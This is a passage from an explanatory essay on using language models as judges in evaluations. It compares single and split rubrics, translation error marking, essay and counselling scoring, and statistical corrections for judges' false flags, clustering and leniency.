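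- In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric with more detail, rules and examples.
- In prompt optimisation, a program called DSPy searches for the wording that gives the smallest error on model-written examples.

The error measure is the average distance between the judge's score $s_i$ and the expert score $e_i$, divided by the range $R$ of the scale so that different scales are comparable:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|s_i - e_i|}{R}$$

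A judge that is one point off on every text has an error of 1/6, or 0.167, on a scale from 0 to 6.

RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That is a comparison with weaker judges, namely GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders and Prometheus, an older open model trained for grading, on the harmful requests. Those judges also used the single rubric, so the gain shows the value of a better judge, not of a better method. To compare methods, the judge has to stay the same:

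| Collection | Split method | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | Five judges, single rubric | Five judges, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted criteria | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.156 |
| Harmful requests | Weighted criteria | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.119 | 0.257 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.058 | 0.092 |

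Weighted criteria did worse than the single rubric with every judge on both collections, although the difference was small for GPT-4.1 on the essays. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the model-written examples too closely. On the harmful requests, the form of the expert score may also have contributed. That score was the number of people, out of three, who judged that the chatbot had complied. If the three mostly agree, nearly all scores are 0 or 3, while a weighted sum of nine subcriteria can easily fall in between.

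With the three weakest judges, the list of items did better than the single rubric on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The questions have up to 22 required items, and Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to check so many at once. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with everything in one prompt, but with only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

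Neither split method quite counts failures. Like the refrigerator checklist, both ignore repetition, and most of the items are things a good answer should contain rather than avoid. The list of items comes closer because it adds up separate yes/no verdicts without weights. RAND's results are therefore a warning that splitting a judgement doesn't automatically make it more accurate, but they don't test whether a judge can count flattery.

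### Marking errors in translations

Translation is the field where professionals use both methods routinely. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, an annotator marks each passage that contains an error, assigns it to a category such as omission or grammar, and labels it major or minor. A formula then adds up the penalties:

$$\text{penalty} = 5\,n_{\text{major}} + n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{punctuation}}$$

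A translation with two major errors, three minor ones and a misplaced comma gets 13.1 penalty points.

Error Span Annotation, or ESA, combines counting with a graded score. The annotator marks major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, and then enters a score from 0 to 100. The instructions describe four ranges:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 95–100 | Perfect |
| 67–94 | Core meaning intact, with minor mistakes |
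| 6–66 | Some meaning preserved, but with major mistakes or significant gaps |
| 0–5 | Nonsense, or unrelated to the source |

No formula connects the marked errors to the score. If a long translation has one major error, the annotator decides whether it still deserves a 70.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared model judges with human annotators under both schemes. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none among the strongest models of late 2026. Two datasets had MQM annotations, one covering 70 language pairs, and a third had ESA annotations for 14 language pairs.

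The researchers computed Krippendorff's alpha between the human annotators, then replaced one of them with the judge and computed it again. Under both schemes, alpha was below 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, for nearly all language pairs, both among people alone and with a judge included.

The model judges counted major errors more reliably than minor ones. On the 70 language pairs, most agreed with people about the number of major errors at least as well as people agreed with each other, but most did significantly worse on minor errors. Minor errors matter more as translation systems improve, because good systems make few major ones.

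Two annotators can also find the same number of errors in different places. F1 measures whether they marked the same ones. It applies the formula for agreement on a rare label (twice the matches divided by all the flags) to the marked passages. These are the values for the smaller MQM collection, which covers English to German and Chinese to English:

| What has to match | Two people | A person and a judge |
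|---|---|---|
| Passages that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Passages marked as major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Passages marked as minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Texts without any error | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 |

The model judges nearly match people on mistranslations but miss most of the punctuation errors that people mark. Even two professionals rarely agree that a text has no errors, because these texts are several paragraphs long and one debatable comma is enough to make them disagree.

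The judges also had to state where each error began and ended. At least 80% of these positions did not match the words the judge had quoted, so Almaghout and colleagues located the errors by searching for the quotations instead. Quotations are therefore more useful than positions to a developer who wants to check a judge's count.

Model judges did better relative to the human baseline with MQM than with ESA. The table shows the number of cases in which a model judge's agreement with people differed significantly from people's agreement with each other. For ESA, a case is one language pair in one domain, such as news.

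| Judge | MQM, 70 cases: judge better | MQM: people better | ESA, 44 cases: judge better | ESA: people better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 28 |

This does not show that judges are better at counting errors than at giving scores. Of Gemini's 25 successes with MQM, 20 were for translations that did not involve English, where the human annotators agreed particularly badly, so a judge could beat their level of agreement without being good. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, human agreement was close to zero or negative, and Gemini agreed much better with one set of annotations than with the other, which suggests that one set was faulty. The two schemes were also used on different texts and languages, by different annotators. Almaghout and colleagues suggest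 that people agree better under ESA because they enter the score directly, but nobody in this study scored the same translations both ways.

The worst failure came in translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and the instructions required a score of 0 for a translation in the wrong variety. The human annotators followed that rule and agreed with each other, with an alpha above 0.90. The judges had the same rule in their prompt but gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate, and alpha between the judges and the annotators was negative.

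A count would not have solved this problem by itself. The judges would still have had to notice the wrong variety. The MQM formula also deducts the same 5 points for a major error whether it covers the whole text or is a single badly mistranslated word. This case needs a separate yes/no check before any scoring.

How well a judge marks errors depends heavily on the model. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had professional translators mark errors in 225 translated test questions in nine languages. Against the translators' marks, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55, Mistral-Large 0.23, GPT-4o mini 0.15 and LLaMA-4 0.13. This F1 counted two marked passages as a match only if at least 80% of the shorter one lay inside the other. That rule is stricter than the one Almaghout and colleagues used, so GPT-5.2 is probably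 well ahead of their four judges. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language. Only one translator marked each language, so there is no figure for how well two professionals would have agreed.

### An overall grade or separate traits

School essays allow another comparison, between one grade for the whole essay and a separate grade for each trait, such as grammar or organisation. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight judges on about 40,000 essays from three collections. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, was the best judge on all three. The table shows its agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, when the prompt named only the traits and the scale and when it included the full rubric.

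| Collection | What the judge grades | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality, 1 to 6 | 0.533 | 0.601 |
| DREsS | Three traits, 1 to 5 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits, 1 to 5 | 0.321 | 0.235 |

The full rubric improved the overall grade but made the trait grades worse. The full ELLIPSE rubric has a paragraph for each of five levels of six traits, and the judge may have had trouble applying them all at once. That explanation fits the autograder results on biology answers, where weaker judges did better with one item at a time.

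Part of the gap between overall and trait grades comes from harsh grading. With the short prompt, Llama's trait grades on ELLIPSE were 0.66 points too low on average, and the judges were particularly harsh on grammar and other matters of form. A steady difference like this lowers weighted kappa even if the judge ranks the essays correctly. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the difference from a small set of human-graded essays and subtracting it. No collection had both kinds of grade, so the rest of the gap may come from differences between the essays. Five of the six ELLIPSE traits concern language, and the ELLIPSE writers were still learning English.

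*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports much better results for separate criteria. Its 103 criteria cover eight tasks in which students had to reason critically about online information in economics or medicine. For 91 of the criteria, replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement within the group of raters. Many of these criteria are more specific than "cohesion" or "syntax", and earlier work cited in the study found that models agree better with people on factual criteria. The best configuration varied by task, so a developer would first need human ratings to find it.

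Models also matched the human total well on these tasks. But that total was the sum of the raters' ratings on the criteria, and no rater had given an overall grade. A judge that adds up criteria has an advantage when the human score is calculated the same way. By the same logic, RAND's single rubric had an advantage on the school essays, where the experts had given one overall grade. The biology experts worked from a list of one-point items, and theirs was the only collection on which splitting the judgement helped.

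Splitting the judgement into separate criteria clearly improved agreement with experts on legal answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge that derives criteria from an expert's model answer to a legal question. One run checks whether the new answer's content is correct, and another checks whether it covers what the model answer requires. This closed most of the gap to expert judgement left by a single overall score. However, the single score was a weak baseline because it came from a simple request for one number, whereas RAND's single rubric described every level. The legal criteria were also written for each answer, while RAND split one general rubric and used the parts for every essay. Splitting probably helps most when the parts contain information that the overall rubric lacks.

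### Counselling sessions

On the MITI scales for motivational interviewing, global scores and counts can lead to different judgements of the same counsellor. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had ten models play the counsellor in 96 scripted conversations, and had the best three do the same in 34 real sessions with patients. Each model replaced every remark by the human counsellor, while the clients' words stayed fixed. A psychiatrist and a psychologist coded the transcripts without being told who had written the replies.

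All ten models had fair to good global scores, and the three used in the real sessions had good ones. The counts distinguished the models from the human expert much more sharply. In the real sessions, 39% of the expert's reflections were complex, compared with up to 96% of a model's. The expert made 1.2 reflections per question, while the models made at least 2.8.

These figures don't establish that the models were better counsellors. The expert's median remark was 7 words long, compared with 27 to 46 for the models, whose longer remarks had more room for reflections. The expert also had to reply in real time to a patient who might react badly. The psychiatrist who did the coding had written the human counsellor's lines in the scripted conversations, so blinding may have been imperfect there.

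The count of failures could not rank the models, because it was zero for all of them. To test whether the coders agreed about failures, the researchers had to instruct Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a bad counsellor in 15 extra transcripts. On the models' ordinary transcripts, a judge that never flags anything would have matched the experts perfectly.

That study used human coders. *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested a model judge on the same kind of counting. GPT-4.1 and two trained coders labelled 72 counsellor messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions.

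| Code | Kappa between GPT-4.1 and the human coders |
|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.66–0.77 |
| Open questions | 0.66–0.69 |
| Complex reflections | 0.00 |

Kappa can be exactly zero when one coder never uses a code, which can easily happen with a rare code and 72 messages. The result is still a problem for automating the MITI, because Jha and colleagues found a large difference between models and the human expert in the share of complex reflections.

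Cardozo and colleagues also had the judge and the coders complete a checklist of 21 steps for each session. The judge's kappa with one coder was 0.67, higher than the 0.53 between the two coders. But Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.487, which suggests that the judge agreed much less with the other coder.

Global scores have produced higher agreement figures. In *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite graded simulated sessions from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as empathy. For ten of the sessions, the intraclass correlation between the model's scores and the average scores of 16 human raters was 0.959, compared with 0.866 between individual raters.

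The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging 16 raters removes most of their individual errors. If those errors are independent, a single human rater would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.866}$, or 0.93, with the average of many raters. The judge was therefore about as good as one typical rater in the panel, which is still a strong result. But only three of the 16 raters were physicians, and the other 13 came from an online platform. The simulated counsellors also ranged from deliberately incompetent to expert, and a high coefficient is easy to reach with such a wide range. Much of the gap between 0.959 for global scores and 0.00 to 0.91 for counts comes from these differences in design.

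### Agreement on single texts and on averages

A judge can disagree with experts about many individual texts and still rank chatbots in the same order. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which two judges of errors can agree: which words are wrong, the number of errors in each text, and the average number of errors for each system. Band scores can be compared only by text and by system average, because they don't mark individual words.

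Agreement usually rises with averaging because errors on single texts partly cancel out. Suppose an expert and a judge score the same $n$ texts from each of many chatbots. Let $B$ be the variance between the chatbots' true averages, $W$ the variance in true quality between texts by the same chatbot, and $E$ the variance of each grader's own errors. The correlations between expert and judge are then

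$$r_{\text{text}} = \frac{B + W}{B + W + E}, \qquad r_{\text{chatbot}} = \frac{B + W/n}{B + W/n + E/n}$$

With $B = 0.1$, $W = 0.3$, $E = 0.6$ and 50 texts per chatbot, the correlation is 0.40 for single texts and 0.90 for chatbots, assuming the judge is not biased towards any chatbot. If it consistently scores some chatbots higher because of their style, for reasons unrelated to quality, and this adds a variance of 0.1 between chatbots, the correlation falls only to 0.38 for single texts but to 0.66 for chatbots. A validation on single texts could easily miss this bias.

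*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports agreement both on single replies and on averages for each model. Each of the 25 models answered 20 prompts five times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all 2,500 replies on five traits, and 151 people from an online platform rated a sample of 300. On single replies, the people agreed poorly with one another, with intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.43. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the people's ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.51 on average.

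The averages for each model still contain noise, because they rest on a median of only 37 human ratings. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability gives a rough estimate of what it would be without that noise:

| Trait | Reliability of the human averages | Correlation of people and judges | Corrected for human noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness: refuses ambiguous requests | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
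| Responsiveness: adapts and engages | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Boldness: original and opinionated | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity: disclaimers, preambles, offers | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Deference: withholds judgement | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The corrected column fits the idea that judges and people agree better about concrete behaviour. Agreement is highest for verbosity, which a reader could almost count, and lowest for deference, which depends partly on what a model refrains from doing. With only 25 models, the reliabilities are uncertain, so the order of the three traits in between means little. The judges may also have used reply length as a shortcut for rating verbosity. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, although noise explains part of that difference too. Laypeople gave graded ratings for all five traits, so the study supports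 using concrete definitions with either method, but it is no evidence that counting works better than grading.

Averaging over judges can mislead in a similar way. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares the average of three model judges with the average of three people on 300 texts. The correlation was 0.78, and the benchmark's developers describe this as at least as high as agreement between people, which was about 0.71 for two individuals. The proper comparison is with a second panel of three people. If the errors of individuals are independent, two such panels would correlate at

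$$\frac{3 \times 0.71}{1 + 2 \times 0.71} = 0.88$$

so the panel of judges falls short of a human panel by 0.10.

### Newer judges

The difference between one verdict and many persists with stronger models. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite as judges of whether a reference text supports an answer. Using closely matched prompts, the judges either gave one verdict on the whole answer or split it into claims and checked each one.

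On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts, the single verdict was more accurate for all four judges, by 7 to 16 percentage points. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, the single verdict led by 2 to 7 points. The gap on ASQA came mainly from answers whose correct label was "partial", where even Opus 4.6 did 14.5 points better with a single verdict, probably because checking the claims in an answer doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions, splitting answers into claims did better, mainly because it caught more unsupported answers.

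This suggests that part-by-part checking works better for failures that are present in the text, such as a false claim or a flattering remark, and that a verdict on the whole text works better for omissions. However, the correct labels came from how the researchers had constructed the answers, not from experts.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people and several model judges scored answers to riddles from 0 to 3 and also sorted them into types, such as a hallucinated answer or a wrong answer from the right category. The model judges and the people agreed well on the score, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.79 to 0.83, but only moderately on the types, with a kappa of 0.38 to 0.52. Agreement on whether the answer was correct at all, measured without weights, was about as high as on the score, so the quadratic weights don't explain the gap.

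People also had difficulty identifying the types of mistake, which the researchers attribute to guidelines that left too much room for interpretation. Classifying mistakes is harder than counting them, and a rubric with nine behaviours requires both. The result supports using rubrics with few, clearly separated behaviours.

Which method agrees better can also depend on how agreement is measured. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Its verdict matched the label 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy, while its scores on four graded qualities matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time. But the graded scores were within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time, and kappa was higher for naturalness, one of the graded qualities (0.719, with quadratic weights), than for factual accuracy (0.642, without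 weights).

The same judge decided whether university students' chemistry answers met specific criteria, and matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions. Giving it five graded examples raised agreement to 80.7%. The original GPT-4 had reached 70.9% in an earlier study, but a much smaller model trained on this task had reached 86.8%. A more capable judge therefore gave more accurate yes/no verdicts, but this did not make up for the lack of human-graded training examples.

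The method that agreed most closely with an expert combines both approaches. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to a break-in on a computer network. Its rubric divides the work into checkpoints, and three judges, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, score each one on a scale. A security expert graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. Quadratic weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and 98% of scores differed by at most one point. The result shows that a scale can work very well when each score covers one specific step, though the study used only one expert, and an agent's actions leave clearer evidence than a conversation does.

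A fairer comparison of band scores and counts would use an expert judgment that resembles neither, such as a choice between two texts. In their study of resistant counselling clients, Chen and colleagues asked their three coders for 50 such choices as well as for scores. Leaving out undecided cases, the majority agreed with the judge's preference 76% of the time on goal persistence and 71% on relational attunement. With a 50% chance of agreeing at random, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.52 and 0.42. For goal persistence, this is better than the 0.38 between the judge's scores and the median human score, so some of the apparent disagreement probably came from how people used the scale. A developer could have experts choose the worse of two conversations, then check whether the band score or the count predicts their choice more often.

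## What happens to a judge's mistakes when they are added up?

Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes on every run, such as wrongly flagging the same polite remark. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took majority votes from repeated runs of the same judge. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, chose the better of two replies 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting barely helped because the runs tended to make the same errors. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for judges from the company MiniMax.

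### Rare failures and false flags

Let $r$ be the true share of utterances that contain a failure, $s$ the share of those failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the false-flag rate, the share of clean utterances that it flags anyway. Correct flags make up a share $s \cdot r$ of all utterances and false flags a share $f(1-r)$, so the judge reports a rate of

$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 1% of its utterances, and the judge catches 80% of the flattery and flags 2% of the clean utterances. The judge then classifies about 97.8% of utterances correctly. The table shows how many of 10,000 utterances the judge flags before and after the developer halves the flattery.

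| | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| False flags | 198 | 199 |
| Reported rate | 2.78% | 2.39% |

The true rate has fallen by half, but the reported rate has fallen by only 14%, because most of the flags were false to begin with and there are as many clean utterances to flag by mistake as before.

With these values of $s$ and $f$, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 9.1%. Above that, it is too low, because the judge misses more cases than it wrongly flags.

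### Correcting the reported rate

Collecting the terms with $r$ gives $q = f + (s-f)\,r$, and solving for the true rate gives

$$r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, (2.78 − 2) / 78 is 1% and (2.39 − 2) / 78 is 0.5%, so the correction recovers both true rates. The correction comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of how common it is, and gave the formula for correcting it.

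*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a model judge's error rates to correct its results. GPT-4.1-mini estimated how often people preferred each of six older chatbots to its rivals. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on 10% of the human-labelled comparisons and used them to correct the win rates estimated from the rest. The correction reduced the average bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

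The width comes partly from the uncertainty about $s$ and $f$, which a developer has to estimate from texts that people have labelled. For rare failures, nearly everything depends on $f$. These are the corrected rates for a reported rate of 2.78%, if $s$ is 80%:

| Assumed false-flag rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.25% |
| 1.5% | 1.63% |
| 2.0% | 1.00% |
| 2.5% | 0.36% |
| 3.0% | −0.29% |

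A developer who hand-labels 500 clean utterances and finds ten false flags estimates the false-positive rate at 2%, with a standard error of 0.63 percentage points. All five rows are compatible with that estimate, including the one with the impossible negative rate. An error in $s$ matters much less. If the judge caught 70% or 90% of the flattery, the corrected rate would be 1.15% or 0.89%, respectively.

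Lee and colleagues include both kinds of uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left(\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-r)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{r^2 s(1-s)}{m_1}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of utterances judged, $m_0$ the number of hand-labelled clean ones and $m_1$ the number of hand-labelled failures. When $r$ is small, the middle term is much more important than the last. In the flattery example, a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 32,000 hand-labelled clean utterances, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

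*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Twelve of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's false-positive rate, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

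With so many labels, the developer might do better without the judge. If people label 5,000 randomly chosen utterances, the failure rate in those labels has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. Using the same labels only to correct the judge gives a standard error of at least 0.26 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, would have beaten human labels alone on their chatbot comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

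A method called prediction-powered inference uses the labels both ways. It starts from the failure rate $h$ in the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the whole collection and on the labelled sample:

$$\hat r = h + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

The analyst chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. If the judge is poor, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds this method more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for yes/no verdicts.

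Newer judges still need hand-labelled data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether points from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs. Its estimated false-flag rate was 3.2%, based on three errors on 94 hand-labelled pairs, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 9%. The researchers sensibly carried this uncertainty into their results and set any negative corrected rate to zero.

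No correction can help when a system reports no failures, because $q = 0$ always gives a corrected rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 test conversations, although a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The judge often detected such problems, and in a later set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But its rubric had no category for a mishandled order, so it recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the software that passed or failed a conversation did not use the judge's scores. A developer who estimates $s$ therefore has to test the whole system, not just the judge.

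### When the judge is worse at judging one model

Lee and colleagues show that a developer can measure $s$ and $f$ on a sample with far more failures than usual and still correct the rate in ordinary conversations. This works only if the judge catches the same share of failures and makes the same share of false flags in both. The assumption is riskier when the developer uses one set of error rates for two chatbots. The corrected difference between them is then

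$$\hat r_A - \hat r_B = \frac{q_A - q_B}{s-f}$$

Since $s - f$ lies between 0 and 1 for any judge that does better than chance, the correction makes the difference larger but never changes its sign. If the judge has ranked the chatbots in the wrong order, the correction makes the mistake look bigger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers to biology questions by two small older models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, so a negative number means the wrong model was ranked first.

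| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The 95% intervals in the first two rows exclude zero, so a developer would have been confident of the wrong answer. The judges could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. With Mistral Large as the judge, $s - f$ was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but widened the intervals to about 100 points. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right but not the size.

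Fiedler recommends that researchers report $s - f$ for each model, with an interval, before they compare corrected rates. Doing so does not guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points, even though the models were almost equally accurate and the judges' error rates did not differ clearly between the two models.

### Long conversations and clustered flags

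False flags accumulate with length. A conversation with $n$ clean utterances collects $f \cdot n$ false flags on average, and if the flags are independent, its chance of at least one is $1 - (1-f)^n$. With a false-flag rate of 2%:

| Clean utterances | Average false flags | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% |

Dividing the count by the number of utterances keeps the average at 2% however long the conversation is. It does not correct a figure such as "the share of conversations with any flattery", which would make a chatbot look worse simply because people talk to it for longer.

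Flags are rarely independent, though. A chatbot that opens one reply with "Great question" is likely to open the next the same way, and a judge that wrongly flags the first opening will probably flag the others. Real failures cluster too, because the same user pursues the same subject from turn to turn. A hundred conversations of 20 utterances therefore contain less information than 2,000 unrelated utterances. If $\rho$ is the correlation between flags in the same conversation, clustering multiplies the variance of the flag rate by

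$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With 20 utterances per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8. The 95% interval around a reported rate of 2.78% is then about 1.2% to 4.4%, compared with about 2.1% to 3.5% if the utterances were independent.

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, tested how much dependence between turns matters in practice. The study looked for associations between 66 turn-by-turn measures and manipulative replies in 202 conversations between five German speakers and four chatbots. Treating all 11,639 turns as independent gave 81 significant associations. Only 47 remained after allowing for dependence, a drop of 42%. In 50 conversations set aside beforehand, 57% of the associations that had passed the stricter analysis held up, compared with 30% of those that had passed only the looser one. The 42% depends on these particular measures and users, and most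 of the measures were not judge flags. But the arithmetic is the same for flags, and 26 of about 30 papers in Schessl's survey of turn-level research did not correct for dependence.

The usual remedy is to resample whole conversations. A program draws 100 conversations at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and computes the flag rate. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Grouping answers by conversation matters even when conversations are very short. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), each conversation had only three answers, yet grouping them increased most of the standard errors for how far the assistants mirrored users' politics.

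Resampling shows how much the rate would vary with other conversations. It can't reveal a false-flag rate of 2%, because that error is present in every resample. A corrected rate also requires resampling the hand-labelled texts, again by whole conversations, since the judge's errors cluster there too.

### Leniency and crowding in band scores

The simplest steady error in a band score is leniency. If a judge scores every text half a level too high, the average over 10,000 texts is also half a level too high. Severity, the opposite error, lowers the average in the same way.

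The most thorough measurement comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay audit by Veerendra Sunkavalli, published in August 2026. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. The judges included five versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus, the newest being 4.6, and smaller Claude, Amazon, Meta and Qwen models, so all are well behind the best models of late 2026.

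On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. The other ten judges were also harsher than the reference. Correlation, the usual measure of agreement, doesn't reveal this 219-point spread, since all 12 judges correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. The ENEM reference is an uncertain standard for harshness because it came from essay-correction websites that published only one score per essay. In ASAP, two trained raters scored every essay. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%, and every judge was harsher than the humans on every set of essays.

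Repeating the scoring did not help much. Sunkavalli measured each judge's dependability over $k$ runs as

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essays}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}/k}$$

the share of the variation in its average scores that comes from differences between essays. Nine judges reached 0.80 with a single run and the other three with two. Yet on three of the four ASAP sets, even the best judge was further from the human scores than the two humans were from each other.

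Subtracting a judge's average severity helped more. Estimating that severity from 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on other ENEM essays from 191 to 160 points, and estimating it from only ten reduced the error to 167. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, which subtracting the same amount from every score cannot remove.

A constant correction also fails if the judge uses only part of the scale. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of this gap comes from errors in the human scores. The essays with the highest human scores include some that the marker overrated, and a second marker would score those lower too. Sunkavalli therefore used one ASAP rater to sort the essays and the other to check the judges. The judges still narrowed the range of scores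 on two of the four essay sets, but the effect was absent on one and reversed on the last.

Crowding at the top of the scale is a more severe form of this problem. Suppose a lenient judge adds one level to every score on a 1-to-5 scale but can't go above 5.

| Chatbot | Scores its replies deserve | True average | Judge's average | Judge's average minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half 2, half 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
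| B | Half 4, half 5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| C | All 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The correction works for A but cannot separate B from C, because the judge gave all their replies the same score. A harsher judge would have distinguished B from C. Developers are most likely to run into this problem when they compare two good chatbots.

### New versions of the same judge

Sunkavalli's audit compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company. In every pair, the new version changed the average score by more than chance could explain.

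| Change of judge | Shift in average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
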